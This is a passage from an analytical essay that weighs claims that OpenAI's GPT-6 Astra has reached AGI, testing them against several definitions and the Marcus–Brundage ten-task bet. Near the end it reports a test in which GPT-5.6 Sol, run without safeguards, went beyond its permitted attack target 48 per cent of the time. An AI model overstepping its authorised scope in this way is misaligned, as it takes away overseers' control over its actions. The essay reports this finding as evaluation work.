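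Jensen Huang was blunter. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim. That doesn't make it false. But Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026), so his September announcement can't have depended on anything new in Astra.

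Since neither man gave a definition, the only way to assess their claims is to try the definitions that other people have proposed.

| Definition or test | GPT-6 Astra's position |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Not tested, though GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed |
| Nilsson's employment test | Fails, because the jobs include physical work |
| OpenAI's charter | Unproven, and Astra missed the standard for employees in Epoch AI's test |
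| Hendrycks and colleagues | No published score, and fails if notes don't count as memory |
| *Levels of AGI*, "emerging" | Meets it, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Not tested across enough tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | Not tested, and some of the tests don't exist |
| ARC Prize's definition | Meets it within ARC-AGI-3's games, unproven for other skills |

Huang's claim is therefore true under the weakest of these definitions, but it was already true under that definition in 2023. Under the more demanding ones, Astra either fails or there is too little evidence that it passes. OpenAI could have supplied some of the missing evidence with its own GDPval test, which measures the kind of work its charter describes, but the company published no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October report in EconoTimes.

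The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, replied to Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had already agreed on a test in December 2024, when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree in it that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI manages eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000.

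The tasks fall into three groups by difficulty.

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
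- **The most accomplished people:** write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics. They allow some tailoring of a system to a task, up to about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they don't allow ten separate systems.

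Astra's best cases are the games and the proofs. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people, but those games are far simpler than most commercial ones, and the task covers "almost any" game. It formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the suggested test under the amended rules is 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with success on all 20. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the release, Marcus (2026) wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is his opinion as a party to the bet, which a panel of judges will decide.

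Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI, and that Marcus had already helped Hendrycks and colleagues write another definition. The number of tasks required supports the first objection, because only six are at the level of ordinary adults or experts. A machine that did all six would still need two from the last group, and even if one of those was formalising proofs, the other would have to be worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Nearly everyone would fail, including most people who are very good at their jobs. So although passing would be impressive evidence of general ability, failing would be only weak evidence that a machine is below human level.

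### Judgements since September

Later assessments have mostly been sceptical. In October Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. Prompt optimisation explains at most part of its ARC-AGI-3 result. The set-up made a large difference, but even Astra's lower score was about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July.

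The autumn's mathematical results raised the question again. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, acknowledged that the system behind OpenAI's October results might be a real step towards AGI, or might depend so much on proof-checking software that it had no use elsewhere. OpenAI had published too little about its methods to tell.

Marcus was firmer in November about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because a machine with general intelligence wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. This standard is too high, because a well-educated adult couldn't have proved the hypothesis however much guidance they had. Needing help with it therefore can't disqualify a machine from being human-level.

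His other argument, that the proof is weak evidence of how Claude would do in medicine or business, is better. Claude relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years preparing, and those fields have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little outside the game. That comparison understates Claude's range, since Claude also writes software and does office work, but he is right that one spectacular result can't show that a system is broadly capable.

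### Different definitions for different purposes

Ability scores are a poor basis for forecasting employment. Hendrycks and colleagues say their own score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing machines on complete pieces of real work for that purpose. A job-based definition with a stated cost and quality is more useful for these forecasts. An ability profile can help explain why a machine fails at a job. For instance, it could show that an agent keeps forgetting a client's preferences because its memory is poor, which better reasoning won't fix.

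An AI system can become dangerous before it meets either kind of definition. Hendrycks and colleagues list several systems that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can design and produce a pandemic virus, one that can attack power grids, and one that can do all of AI research without people. None of these needs to recognise a tune or remember yesterday's conversation, although hearing and memory storage make up a fifth of the AGI score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, while it still lacked much of what a definition of AGI requires. Regulators worried about cyberattacks should therefore directly measure how well AI systems can carry them out.

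They also need to know how a system tends to behave. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. A definition that covers only abilities would miss this difference.

A contract or a law needs a definition that an outsider can apply on a particular date, even when one side could lose a lot of money. Hendrycks and colleagues' score is unsuitable because graders may disagree and a company could train its models on questions similar to those in the test. DeepMind's private tests and independent checks would work better once the tests exist.

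The bet between Marcus and Brundage is closer to a usable contract than either, because it names the tasks, sets a deadline and spending limit, and requires judges acceptable to both men. Even so, Marcus and Brundage had to clarify what they meant by an obituary and soften the mathematics task after other researchers raised concerns, and the judges will still have to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber". OpenAI and Microsoft, with far more at stake, eventually removed AGI from their agreement. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by naming the particular ability they want to regulate, such as attacking a power grid, rather than AGI.
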